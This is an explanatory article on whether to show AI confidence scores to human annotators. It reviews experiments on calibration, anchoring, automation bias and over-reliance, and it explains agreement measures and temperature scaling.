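# Showing model confidence scores to human annotators: effects on labels and agreement, and how to measure them

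## What annotators are shown and why it can change their answers

Annotators attach labels to items such as texts or images. Those hired through an online platform are called crowd workers. In a typical task, the annotator reads a forum comment and presses one of two buttons, "toxic" or "not toxic". Many projects add a line beside the comment, such as "Model: toxic, 87% confident". Here "toxic" is the model's suggested label, and 87% is its confidence score, which is meant to be the probability that the label is correct. A hint is anything from the model that the annotator sees before giving a final answer, whether the label, the score or both.

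Developers use the finished labels to train models on the same task, to score models in tests, and to supervise what AI systems produce. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, for example, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers judge whether sentences from Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. In each of these uses, the human label is supposed to add something that the model's own label lacks. A hint that moves the human towards the model's answer reduces that contribution. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the extreme case, a "spoon-fed" rater who always defers to the AI assistant and so cancels the benefit of human rating.

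Projects show hints anyway, because confirming a suggestion looks quicker and cheaper than working out an answer, and because a tired annotator about to choose the wrong label may notice that the model disagrees. But hints may not save time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes from a codebook. On the main dataset, annotators without help spent an average of 54 seconds per excerpt, while those who saw tags from the language model GPT-4 spent between 66 and 79 seconds, depending on the display. Part of the increase may come from an extra question about the quality of the suggestions, which only the assisted groups answered. Still, no assisted group was faster, and their labels moved markedly towards the model's.

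### Where the number comes from

At least four different calculations can produce "87% confident", and nothing on the screen tells them apart.

A conventional classifier computes a score for each possible label and rescales the scores to add up to 1. The highest rescaled score is the confidence score.

A large language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. If the model's answer is a single-token label, the probability of that token can serve as the confidence score. For an answer of $T$ tokens, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) combines the token probabilities using the geometric mean, $(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_T)^{1/T}$, so that a long answer does not get a lower score just because it is long.

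Some commercial services do not release token probabilities, as Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) point out in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. Confidence must then be estimated from the model's text alone. The simplest method is to ask the model for a number between 0 and 100, but the answers tend to cluster on a few values. When Merdjanovska and colleagues tried this with the open model Qwen3-32B on a standard set of movie-review sentences, it gave only eight different values, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. An annotator who sees 95% beside half the items gets little help from the scores in choosing which ones to check.

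The alternative is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and count its answers. Jain and colleagues sampled their fact-checking model 50 times, discarded badly formatted samples, took the majority verdict, and used the share of samples that matched it as the confidence. Their raters then saw lines such as "low (65%)". Fewer samples give a coarser score, so four samples of a yes-or-no question can only produce 50%, 75% or 100%.

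Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that a model's token probabilities can track its accuracy well while its written confidence does not, or the reverse. So a dataset that records "0.87" without the method used to get it is hard to interpret later.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several leading models a quiz in which they had to read values off charts, and asked for a confidence with each answer. Three of the models came out like this, on 102 answers each:

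| Model | Mean stated confidence | Correct answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.9% | 97.1% | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 97.8% | 84.3% | +13.5 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 89.3% | 97.1% | −7.8 |

Gemini was overconfident on this quiz, and Fable was underconfident. An annotator would have seen nearly the same confidence score beside Gemini's answers as beside GPT-5.6 Sol's, although Gemini was wrong about five times as often.

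Comparing average confidence with average accuracy over a whole test is a weak check, since a model whose confidence is too high on half the items and too low on the other half can pass it. The usual remedy is to sort the answers into bins by confidence (80–90%, 90–100% and so on) and measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. The average of these gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it, is called the expected calibration error.

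Models are more often overconfident than underconfident, and their overconfidence grows as the task gets harder. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Across all the question sets, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. On the hardest items of a test about life expectancy, their stated confidence was 34% where the true probability was under 10%. On easy tests, most of the models were underconfident. This pattern is a problem for annotation because annotators presumably most want help with difficult comments.

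Newer models are not reliably better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), a test of four-option questions, five of 15 models got a worse calibration score than they would have by guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence each time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the published reports for nine recent model releases and found calibration results in none of them. A project therefore can't simply look the figure up and has to measure calibration itself, on its own kind of items, against labels it trusts.

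A confidence score helps annotators decide which answers to check only if it is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Good calibration does not guarantee this. A model that attaches 70% to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its score is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging an author's age from a text. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers.

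### Four ways a hint changes an answer

Suppose an annotator is leaning towards "not toxic", reads "Model: toxic, 87% confident", and presses "toxic". The data will contain the same label whichever of the following happened.

The hint may have carried useful information, for example if the comment contained a slur the annotator did not know. If the model is right more often than the annotator on comments of this kind, it is reasonable for the annotator to give its label some weight, and how much depends on both error rates. The annotator's final label may well be more accurate as a result, but it is no longer independent of the model.

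Alternatively, the hint may have acted as an anchor, a value seen beforehand that pulls a judgement towards it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this effect in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Because the wheel's number carried no information about the United Nations, the shift towards it could be attributed to anchoring. A model's hint usually does carry some information, so in annotation, anchoring means only the part of the shift that the information does not justify, which is much harder to isolate.

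Crowd workers also anchor on what they see first. In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) asked workers whether a document was relevant to a search topic. One group first saw only the document's age, its length and a meaningless random number. They had to choose a label from those details, and could revise it once the title and text appeared. Their final labels were right 67% of the time, against 81% for workers who saw everything at once. The loss in accuracy disappeared when workers saw the text first and the other details second.

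In that experiment, however, the anchor was the worker's own earlier guess, whereas a model's hint is someone else's answer. Another of Eickhoff's experiments is a closer match, because its buttons displayed how many earlier workers had picked each option. When the counts were invented, workers chose "relevant" more often as its displayed count rose, whether or not it was correct. Even with real counts, accuracy fell from 80% to 76%. These counts were informative, since they came from workers who were right about four times in five, but later workers apparently copied the early mistakes too.

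Anchoring also occurs outside experiments. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, analysed more than 300,000 labels from the routine evaluation of Microsoft's search engine Bing. When a worker's first label in a session was "bad", later labels were 9% more likely to be "bad", and this effect lasted for about ten items.

Few requesters (the people who commission crowd work) seem to plan for this. In *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021) reviewed 27 papers from HCOMP, a conference on human computation. They could not rule out anchoring in 81% of the papers, though they judged this from task descriptions and did not test for the bias. Only eight papers even partly accounted for cognitive biases. Their checklist has 12 questions to answer before collecting data. One asks whether workers learn anything about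 other people's evaluations, and another whether they might fix on a reference point. A displayed model label gives workers a reference point and is much like another person's evaluation.

Annotators can also rely on a model to save effort. Automation bias, a term from research on pilots and other operators of complex machines, means accepting an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 students monitor a simulated flight. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce six events, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid made a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it an average of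 3.92 times. In toxicity labelling, the matching errors would be missing a toxic comment because the model did not flag it and confirming a flag that is wrong.

In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid got 88.7 out of 100 responses right, compared with 83.7 for students without it, so an aid can cause automation bias and still be worth having. The students with the aid put its reliability at about 82%, when it was 94%, so too much trust in the aid seems a poor explanation for why they skipped the check. More likely, checking took attention that they needed elsewhere. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, experts show automation bias too, and neither training nor instructions prevent it.

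Thomas and colleagues found that Bing's workers spent less time on each label as a session went on, while their scores became more similar. The researchers interpreted this as declining mental effort rather than growing skill. A tired worker can save effort by accepting a suggested label.

Finally, the hint can signal what the requester expects. Because the requester chose to show it, a worker may reasonably guess that the requester believes it, or that the quality checks will reward agreement with it. Thomas and colleagues report that workers on Bing's platform can lose access to a task if they disagree too often with the requester's reference labels or with other workers. If those other workers see the same hint, following it is the safe choice even for someone who thinks it is wrong. Draws and colleagues list a related concern, social desirability, where workers answer differently because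 others may examine their answers. Neither paper measures how many labels this pressure changes when the hint comes from a model.

### What the score adds to the label

An annotator who sees only a suggested label has to decide from the comment itself how carefully to check that label. A confidence score can also affect this decision, by giving the annotator a reason to accept a label with a high score or check one with a low score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarise earlier research similarly, saying that people are likely to act on a wrong answer that sounds confident and to double-check a right answer that sounds hesitant.

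Whether confidence scores help annotators direct their attention depends on how accurate the scores are. Suppose a model labels 1,000 comments and gives 600 of them a score of 95%, and annotators accept those 600 labels without checking so they can concentrate on the rest. If the model is right about 95% of the 600, the annotators miss 30 wrong labels. If it is right about only 80%, they miss 120.

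Over-reliance is following the model when it is wrong, more often than unaided annotators would make the same error. Suppose a model mislabels 100 comments. Unaided annotators make the same mistake on 25 of them, and annotators who see the model's hint make it on 40, so over-reliance is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the unaided rate matters because some comments mislead both people and models, and without that baseline every shared error would look like deference. Under-reliance is answering wrongly when the hint was right. It has no baseline subtracted and includes errors by annotators who never looked at the hint, so a high figure does not by itself show distrust of the model.

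The baseline has to come from blind labels, which annotators give without having seen a hint for the item. A label given after seeing a hint is a hinted label.

Projects commonly judge the quality of their labels by how far annotators agree, and raw agreement flatters them. If two annotators each call 20% of comments toxic, and press the buttons at random in those proportions, they will agree on 68% of comments ($0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8$). Kappa is a measure of agreement that subtracts this chance component:

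$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of items on which the two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance from how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two annotators in the example agree on 88% of comments, kappa is $(0.88 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68)$, or about 0.63. Because $p_e$ doesn't account for a hint that both annotators read, kappa can rise when they defer to the same model.

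## Whether to show the score, and what experiments have found

To measure the effect of a confidence score, an experiment has to compare annotators who see only a suggested label with annotators who also see its score. If the comparison group sees no suggested label, any difference in the answers could come from either the label or the score. Few experiments make this comparison. In the best-known one, from 2020, participants predicted incomes, a task only loosely similar to labelling texts or images.

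### More switching, no gain in accuracy

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether people profiled in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status, and showed how many in ten people with each attribute earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice profiles, each worker did 40 more. For each one, the worker made a prediction, saw information from a model, chose between their own prediction and the model's, and then learned the right answer. Workers earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

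The researchers varied three things, which made eight versions of the experiment with nine workers in each. Half the workers saw the score. Half saw the model's prediction, while the rest had to decide without it whether to hand the question over. For half, the model had no access to marital status. So only 36 workers saw a suggested label, 18 with a score and 18 without.

Zhang and colleagues drew eight profiles from each of five confidence bands, from 50–60% up to 90–100%, because a random sample would have contained few that the model was unsure about. This made the set harder than usual, and the model was right on 75% of these profiles, compared with 84% of ordinary test profiles. The workers' first predictions were right 65% of the time.

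Workers who saw the score switched to the model's answer more often (p = .035), and nearly all of the increase came from profiles where the model's confidence was above 80%. Below that, the score made little difference, apart from a slight drop in switching when confidence was under 60%. Workers who did not see the score switched at about the same rate at every confidence level. Those who saw the score evidently read it and adjusted in a sensible direction, but their final answers were no more accurate than those of workers who never saw it.

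Zhang and colleagues explain this by saying that the people and the model found the same profiles hard. Some arithmetic shows why that matters. On a yes-or-no question, whenever the worker and the model disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let $d$ be the share of items on which they disagree, $q$ the share of those disagreements in which the model is right, and $\Delta s$ the change in how often the worker switches. If the worker can't tell good suggestions from bad ones within a band, accuracy in that band changes by

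$$d \cdot \Delta s \cdot (2q - 1)$$

In the high-confidence bands, $d$ is small because the workers also find these profiles easy. In the low-confidence bands, $q$ is close to one half, so switching to the model's answer has little effect on accuracy. Suppose that in the top band the workers and the model disagree on 10% of profiles, the model is right in 80% of those disagreements, and showing the score raises switching by 20 points. Accuracy then rises by 1.2 points. Suppose that in the bottom band they disagree on 40% of profiles, the model is right in 52% of those disagreements, and showing the score lowers switching by 10 points. Accuracy then falls by less than 0.2 points.

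The experiment had seventy-two workers, too few to detect a small gain or loss in label quality. It does show that annotators can trust a model more selectively without producing better labels. For the labels to improve much, the annotators would need to be clearly better than the model on the items where its confidence is low. Zhang and colleagues tried to create such an advantage by withholding marital status from the model, but this lowered the model's accuracy by only one point, so the extra information gave the workers very little advantage.

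### Better and worse models

Hints can also raise accuracy without helping people tell good suggestions from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier deception-detection experiment by Lai and Tan, in which the model was right 87% of the time and people 51%. With a gap that wide, anything that persuades people to accept more suggestions will make them more accurate, even if they accept wrong ones as readily as right ones. A project that tests a score display with a model far better than its annotators may see a similar gain and wrongly conclude that the score helped them judge the suggestions.

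Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, varied the quality of the model. They had 135 Mechanical Turk workers each sort 192 noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. For each photograph, the worker chose a label, saw an image classifier's suggestion, chose again, and then learned the right answer. One classifier was worse than the average person, one was about equal and one was better. Between 20 and 24 workers saw each combination of classifier and display.

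The confidence display lowered the odds of a correct final label by 23% with the worst classifier, raised them by 14% with the best, and had no significant effect with the middle one. These changes are small. If workers who saw only the label were right on 75% of photographs, workers who also saw the confidence would be right on about 70% with the worst classifier and about 77% with the best. The display also made workers change their first answers more often with the two weaker classifiers and less often with the strongest, which is nearly the opposite of what a project would want.

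The researchers suspect that calibration explains the pattern, since the worst classifier was also the worst calibrated and its scores may have misled people. They acknowledge that their design can't separate poor calibration from poor accuracy. The displays also differed in how much they showed. Workers in the label-only groups saw one highlighted category, while the other groups saw all 16 categories in shades of green, darker for higher confidence, so they also learned which labels the classifier ranked second and third. Some of the extra changes may have been to those labels. The regression adjusts for the noise in the photograph but apparently not for differences between workers. Because each worker gave 192 answers, this probably makes the small effects look more certain than they are.

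Even so, the result fits the arithmetic above. Whether a display helps depends on how often the model is right when the annotator disagrees with it, and a project team can estimate that from blind labels before showing anyone a score.

### Ten displays for the same fact-checking task

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the experiment closest to real annotation work. They started with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters had judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the majority verdict served as the correct label. The AI assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training in fact-checking. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim, and labelled the sentence accurate or inaccurate.

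Jain and colleagues divided workers from the platform Prolific into ten groups averaging 72 people, with each worker in only one group. One group worked without help. Eight groups saw different combinations of the assistant's search results, evidence, reasoning, label and score. The last group saw two outputs side by side, one with arguments that the sentence was accurate and the other with arguments that it was not. All the assisted groups read warnings that the assistant could be wrong.

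The groups rated only the 611 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 75% or lower, and the main analysis covers the 280 on which it was 62% or lower. Confidence could not fall below 50% because the assistant chose between two labels by majority vote. It was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so anyone who always followed it would have done worse than the unaided workers, who were right 67.3% of the time. One caption in the paper gives the unaided figure as 69.3%, but only 67.3% agrees with the paper's separate results for sentences the assistant got right and wrong.

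Evidence with search results was the only display that significantly improved accuracy, to 73.3% (p = .023). Workers who saw it did better when the assistant's hidden label was right (79.3%, against 71.3% unaided) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5%). The displays that included the label raised accuracy when the label was right but lowered it when the label was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Workers who saw the label and score were significantly less accurate overall than those who saw only the evidence (p = .043).

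The table covers the sentences the assistant got wrong. It compares each display with no help, using odds calculated from the paper's regression coefficients:

| What the workers saw | Change in the odds of a correct answer | p |
|---|---|---|
| Label | between −16% and −29% | above .054 |
| Label and score | −30% | .042 |
| Evidence, reasoning and labels | −54% | below .001 |
| Evidence, reasoning, labels and score | −47% | below .001 |

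Unaided workers were right on 61.5% of these sentences. A 30% fall in the odds of being right would lower that to about 53%, and a 54% fall would lower it to about 43%. The first row has two figures because, for the label alone, the paper gives only a range that covers several displays.

### Did the score cause the over-reliance?

Jain and colleagues conclude that workers tend to over-rely when they see the label with either the reasoning or the score. Their evidence about the score comes from the first two rows of the table, where showing the label and score together produced significant over-reliance but showing the label alone did not.

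That doesn't show that adding the score made the difference. The two p-values fall on either side of the conventional .05 line, but each compares one display with no help, not the two displays with each other. The estimates for the two displays differ by somewhere between 0.01 and 0.18 in log-odds, the regression's units. The standard error of the label-and-score estimate is 0.18, and a direct comparison between two assisted groups of similar size would have about the same standard error. Chance alone would commonly produce a difference of about 0.18.

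The difference is reversed in the last two rows, where workers also saw evidence and reasoning. The group with the score over-relied slightly less than the group without it, again by less than one standard error. When the assistant was right, the two groups were almost level, at 84% with the score and 86% without. If the score caused over-reliance in the simpler display, it is unclear why it didn't do so in the fuller one. A simpler explanation is that the label and the reasoning made workers more likely to agree with the assistant, and the score had little further effect.

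The score may still have had an effect. The standard errors are so large that a true effect of five percentage points in either direction could easily have gone undetected.

The experiment does show that workers over-relied on the model even when they saw a low confidence score. The score was never above 62% on the 280 sentences, which is not much better than chance for a two-way choice, and the screen marked such scores as "low".

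One possible reason is that people read 60% as "probably right". To see that they should ignore it, they would need to know that they were right 67% of the time on their own. Another is that these workers never saw a score above 75%, so they had no high scores to compare the low ones with. A later wave of the same study counts against the second explanation. Its workers rated all 1,918 sentences, most of which had high scores. On the 280 difficult ones, workers who saw the full display of evidence, reasoning, labels and score were still less accurate than unaided workers (70.0% against 74.1%, p = .004).

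The workers in that later wave came from the same pool and had more practice. Without help, they were right on 82.7% of the full set, up from 75.1% in the first wave. The assistant was still right on only about 60% of the hard sentences, so the workers now had less to gain from following it and more to lose. That probably explains why a display that had made no overall difference now lowered accuracy. Evidence alone no longer helped, but it did not lower accuracy.

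This result doesn't show that the score caused the effect either. The same display without the score did not differ significantly from no help (p above .06), but the estimates for the two displays were again about one standard error apart.

In an additional test, Jain and colleagues offered workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right, but workers who saw evidence, reasoning and labels without a score still over-relied heavily. Help of any kind slowed workers down. They seemed to take longer when the display included the score, especially when it also included the reasoning, though the paper does not report a test of this difference. The extra time could mean that workers were thinking harder about the score, but it did not make them more accurate.

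### Few experiments isolate the score

Jain and colleagues appear to have run the only annotation experiment of 2025 or 2026 that compared annotators who saw a label with annotators who saw the same label and its score. Zhang and colleagues and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues both made this comparison earlier, but only two of the three experiments involved labelling texts or images.

Other recent experiments are similar but leave out one of the two groups. Schroeder and colleagues presented suggested tags to annotators in three forms, none with a score. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) tested suggested labels accompanied by explanations on news articles, also without a score.

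In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowd workers claims to fact-check, along with a model's verdict and a number for its certainty. They varied whether the number was high or low but always showed it, so their results can show how people respond to different scores but not what happens without one. Workers overwhelmingly named the underlying evidence as the most useful thing on the screen, whether the certainty was high or low.

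When the pilot participants had to decide whether each claim was true, with no time limit, they often read the evidence and ignored the model. To make people pay attention to the model, Warren and colleagues then changed the question to whether to use the model's prediction or do more research, and added a five-minute limit. An annotation project presumably wants annotators to read the evidence and ignore the model, as the pilot participants often did.

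### How people react to high scores

The workers in Zhang's experiment followed the model more when its score was high. Results from other experiments are less consistent. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with AI partners. The partner's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and how much it mattered depended on the quality of the partner's explanation. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites Rechkemmer and Yin's finding that a model's stated confidence affected whether people believed its answers were right, but that the accuracy people observed for themselves had a stronger effect on whether they accepted the answers.

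If observed accuracy counts for more, an annotator who catches a few confident mistakes may stop believing high scores. *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2021) reports results that might be an example. In the study, 54 Mechanical Turk workers each sorted 79 customer enquiries to a phone company into 21 categories, such as "Network Complaints" and "Swap Device". One group had no help. The other two saw a model's five most probable labels, each with its probability shown as a percentage and a blue bar. One of these groups had a weak model, whose top label was right 44% of the time, and the other had a stronger model, right 59% of the time.

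Workers with the weak model labelled 79% of enquiries correctly, compared with 78% for workers with the strong model and 72% for those without help. The weak model often gave very high scores to wrong labels, while the strong model's scores were more moderate. When the top label was wrong, workers accepted it 11% of the time from the weak model and 26% of the time from the strong one. Desmond and colleagues suggest that the weak model's confident mistakes made workers suspicious, so they checked its other suggestions more carefully.

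That is plausible, but the two models made different mistakes. The weak model was wrong on more than half of the enquiries, many of which were probably easy for a person. The strong model was trained on ten times as many examples, so its remaining mistakes were more likely to be on enquiries that people also find confusing. Workers might have picked the same wrong labels without any help, but the paper does not report how often the unaided group made each of these errors. No group saw the top five labels without their percentages either, so the effect of the score itself is unknown. Workers did notice confident errors. One who used the strong model wrote, "Sometimes it was clearly way off the mark and had very high confidence."

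People may also resist a high score when it accompanies an accusation. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people assessed whether someone was being deceptive after seeing an AI's assessment. When the AI leaned towards "deceptive" but was indecisive, their answers differed from the AI's by an average of about 6 points in the low-accuracy condition and 8 in the high-accuracy one. When the AI was very confident, the differences were 39.5 and 26.4 points, respectively. Some of this may reflect the measure, since a more extreme judgement leaves more room to differ from it. Still, calling a comment toxic is a kind of accusation, and a project shouldn't assume that "toxic, 97%" will influence annotators as much as "not toxic, 97%".

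In ordinary annotation, workers usually don't learn the right answer after each item, unlike the participants in Zhang's and Tejeda Lemus's experiments, so they can catch only the model errors that are obvious to them. They could therefore trust a model for a long time even if it is confidently wrong about subtle cases.

### Effects on the annotator's own confidence

Many projects ask annotators how sure they are of each label and use the answers to weight labels or pick items for review. Showing the model's confidence may interfere with this.

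Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 crowd workers make 120 income predictions in three blocks of 40. The workers predicted alone in the first block, saw a model's prediction and confidence for each profile in the second, and worked alone again in the third. They also reported their confidence in each prediction, from 51% to 100%. In the second block, the model was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was also 80%. Workers on their own were right about 64% of the time.

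The researchers measured the distance between each worker's average confidence and the model's. This distance shrank by 0.42 standard deviations when the model appeared, and in the third block, without the model, it was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. Workers always gave their first prediction and confidence before they saw the model's for that profile, so any influence on these ratings came from scores they had seen on earlier profiles. The shift was weaker among the half of workers who learned after every prediction whether they had been right. By the third block, their distance from the model no longer differed significantly from what it was at the start.

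All six groups in this experiment saw the model's confidence. They differed in whether workers got feedback and in whether the model advised, acted as an equal partner, or made the decisions itself. No group did the 120 predictions without a model or saw the model's predictions without its confidence scores, so there may be other explanations for the results. Most workers were less confident than the model, so if people become more confident as a task gets familiar, their confidence could move towards the model's average even if they never saw its scores. The workers did not get more accurate over the three blocks, but this doesn't rule out the familiarity explanation, because people can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

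Li and colleagues reply that some workers who began more confident than the model became less confident, which a general rise in confidence would not produce. But people who give unusually high ratings in one block tend to give more ordinary ratings in the next, because extreme results are partly chance. This effect and a general rise could together produce both changes. A group that did all three blocks alone would have shown whether they did, and a group that saw only the model's predictions would have shown whether the score was responsible.

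Better evidence comes from the two groups, 90 workers in all, who were given the model's advice. They rated their confidence on each profile before and after seeing the advice. Their average confidence was 7.9 points from the model's before the advice and 3.0 points from it after. Practice is unlikely to explain a change within a single profile. Seeing the model's label might, though, because people feel surer when someone agrees with them, and the label matched the worker's first answer in 69% of cases.

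For annotation, the worry is that annotators' confidence ratings become less informative about their accuracy. In the first block, workers with higher average confidence were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.17. In the second and third blocks, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.03, neither distinguishable from zero. Even the first correlation was too weak to be much use, and the paper does not test whether the drop is larger than chance. But a project that relies on annotators' confidence should collect it before showing the model's score, ideally from annotators who have not recently seen such scores.

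### Using the score to assign items

A project can use confidence scores to decide which items people label, without showing anyone the scores. It keeps the model's label when the confidence is above a threshold and sends the remaining items to people. Jain and colleagues tested this on their 1,918 sentences with a threshold of 62%.

The model alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority answer from unaided workers was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, the workers' majority answer was right 71.3% of the time and the model only 60.5%. Giving those sentences to the workers and leaving the rest to the model raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, significantly better than the model alone (p = .012). The gain is modest because it comes from only 15% of the sentences. The figures imply that the model was right about 92% of the time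 on the other 85%, and the workers would have had trouble improving on that.

Jain and colleagues then showed the evidence, without label or score, to a new set of workers on the low-confidence sentences. The majority answer was right on 84.5% of the 280, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Some of that extra gain probably came from practice, because this round was open to people who had taken part before. In the later wave, experienced workers under the same arrangement reached 90.3% without any help and 90.5% with the evidence. So assigning items by confidence reliably improved accuracy, but the evidence added little once the workers knew the task. The full display, with labels and score, lowered overall accuracy to 88.9%.

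The researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which probably inflates the gain a little. A project that copies the method should choose its threshold on one set of items and check it on another.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) similarly sent 122 low-confidence test items to people. The model was right on only 46 of them. Showing people the model's two most likely answers improved their accuracy by 17.4 points on the items the model got right, and by a non-significant 5.3 points on the items it got wrong. According to the paper, however, people who saw model outputs on the low-confidence items adopted the model's wrong answers more often than not.

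### Deciding whether to display it

The evidence is thin, but most of it points towards keeping the score off the annotator's screen and using it behind the scenes.

The score influenced Zhang's workers most on high-confidence items, where it led them to agree with the model more often. If the model is right on 95% of such items, an annotator who confirms its label adds very little, and the project could accept the label and pay for blind labels on a random sample instead. If the model is overconfident, showing the score encourages annotators to approve its mistakes. Over the full set of sentences in Jain's study, no display made workers more accurate than the model alone.

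In Jain's experiment, showing the score didn't make people more careful on low-confidence items, where human effort is more useful. Zhang's workers switched slightly less often when the score was below 60%, but they didn't become more accurate. An annotator who receives only low-confidence items doesn't need a score beside each one, because the project can state once, in the instructions, that the model has low confidence on all of them.

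The case for showing the score is strongest when a project needs accurate labels quickly, does not need them to be independent of the model, and has already decided to show the suggested label. The score might help then. The best classifier in the experiment by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues gave a small improvement, and Jain's results do not show that adding a score to a label makes matters worse. But the model should be well calibrated on the project's own items, and the annotators should be better than the model at the items it scores low. The project can check both with a few hundred blind labels. If either condition fails, showing the score is unlikely to help, and with a poorly calibrated model it may do harm.

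All of these experiments used questions with a correct answer. Whether a comment is toxic is partly a matter of judgement, and annotators from different backgrounds may disagree for good reasons. For such tasks, nobody can calculate how much showing the score improves accuracy. The finding that people's answers move towards the model's still applies. If the labels are meant to record what people think, this movement makes them a worse record, even when the model's answer is reasonable.

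The models were also much weaker than current ones. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues used an image classifier from the 2010s, and Jain and colleagues used a version of Gemini from 2024. People will usually outperform a better model on fewer items, and there is no particular reason to reuse the 62% threshold. Each project has to test where its own annotators still outperform its model, and repeat the test whenever the model changes or the annotators become more experienced.

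## Choosing the form of the hint and when it appears

A project that uses blind labels to find where annotators outperform the model can use the same labels to check whether the model's confidence score is accurate enough to display. It should check this before choosing a format, because a misleading score isn't useful in any format.

### Checking the score and correcting it

Good calibration on one task doesn't mean a model will be well calibrated on another. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly on Sánchez's chart quiz. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, had the same model label texts for a range of social-science tasks. On the median task, it gave at least 90% confidence to 76% of the items but was right on only 74% of those. The low reasoning setting they used may have contributed to this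 overconfidence.

Ibrahim and Zaki focused on Jev, a "decision model" that picks from a fixed list of labels and returns a probability for each one. When Jev's confidence was at least 90%, it was right 97.5% of the time on figurative language but only 61% of the time on toxicity in conversations. Its worst task was judging empathy in peer-support dialogues, where it gave at least 90% confidence to 78% of the items and was right on 38% of those, barely above its 37% accuracy on the whole task. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend a small check against trusted labels for every concept a project annotates.

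The check should use the same prompt and layout as the real run. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), seven language models all reported lower confidence on tweets given in batches of six than on the same tweets given one at a time. Scores that are well calibrated for single items may therefore be miscalibrated for batches.

A small sample is enough to detect a failure as bad as Jev's on empathy. With 50 high-confidence items, a project can estimate an accuracy of 38% to within about 14 percentage points, which is well below 90%. Telling 90% from 85% requires about 400 items, which give a margin of roughly three points.

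Confidence scores need to be checked against accuracy separately for each label. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in every answer, and 80% of its answers are "not toxic". If it is right on 96% of its "not toxic" answers and 66% of its "toxic" answers, its overall accuracy is exactly 90% ($0.8 \times 0.96 + 0.2 \times 0.66$). Its confidence matches its overall accuracy, yet about a third of the comments marked "toxic, 90%" are not toxic.

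If the scores are too high or too low but still tend to be higher on right answers, the project can correct them. Temperature scaling works on the raw scores that a classifier produces before it rescales them to add up to 1. It divides them all by one number, $T$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the raw score for label $k$, and $p_k$ is the corrected probability. The project chooses the value of $T$ that best fits its checked labels. A value above 1 lowers the model's confidence without changing its chosen label. With two labels and $T = 2$, for example, 87% becomes 72%.

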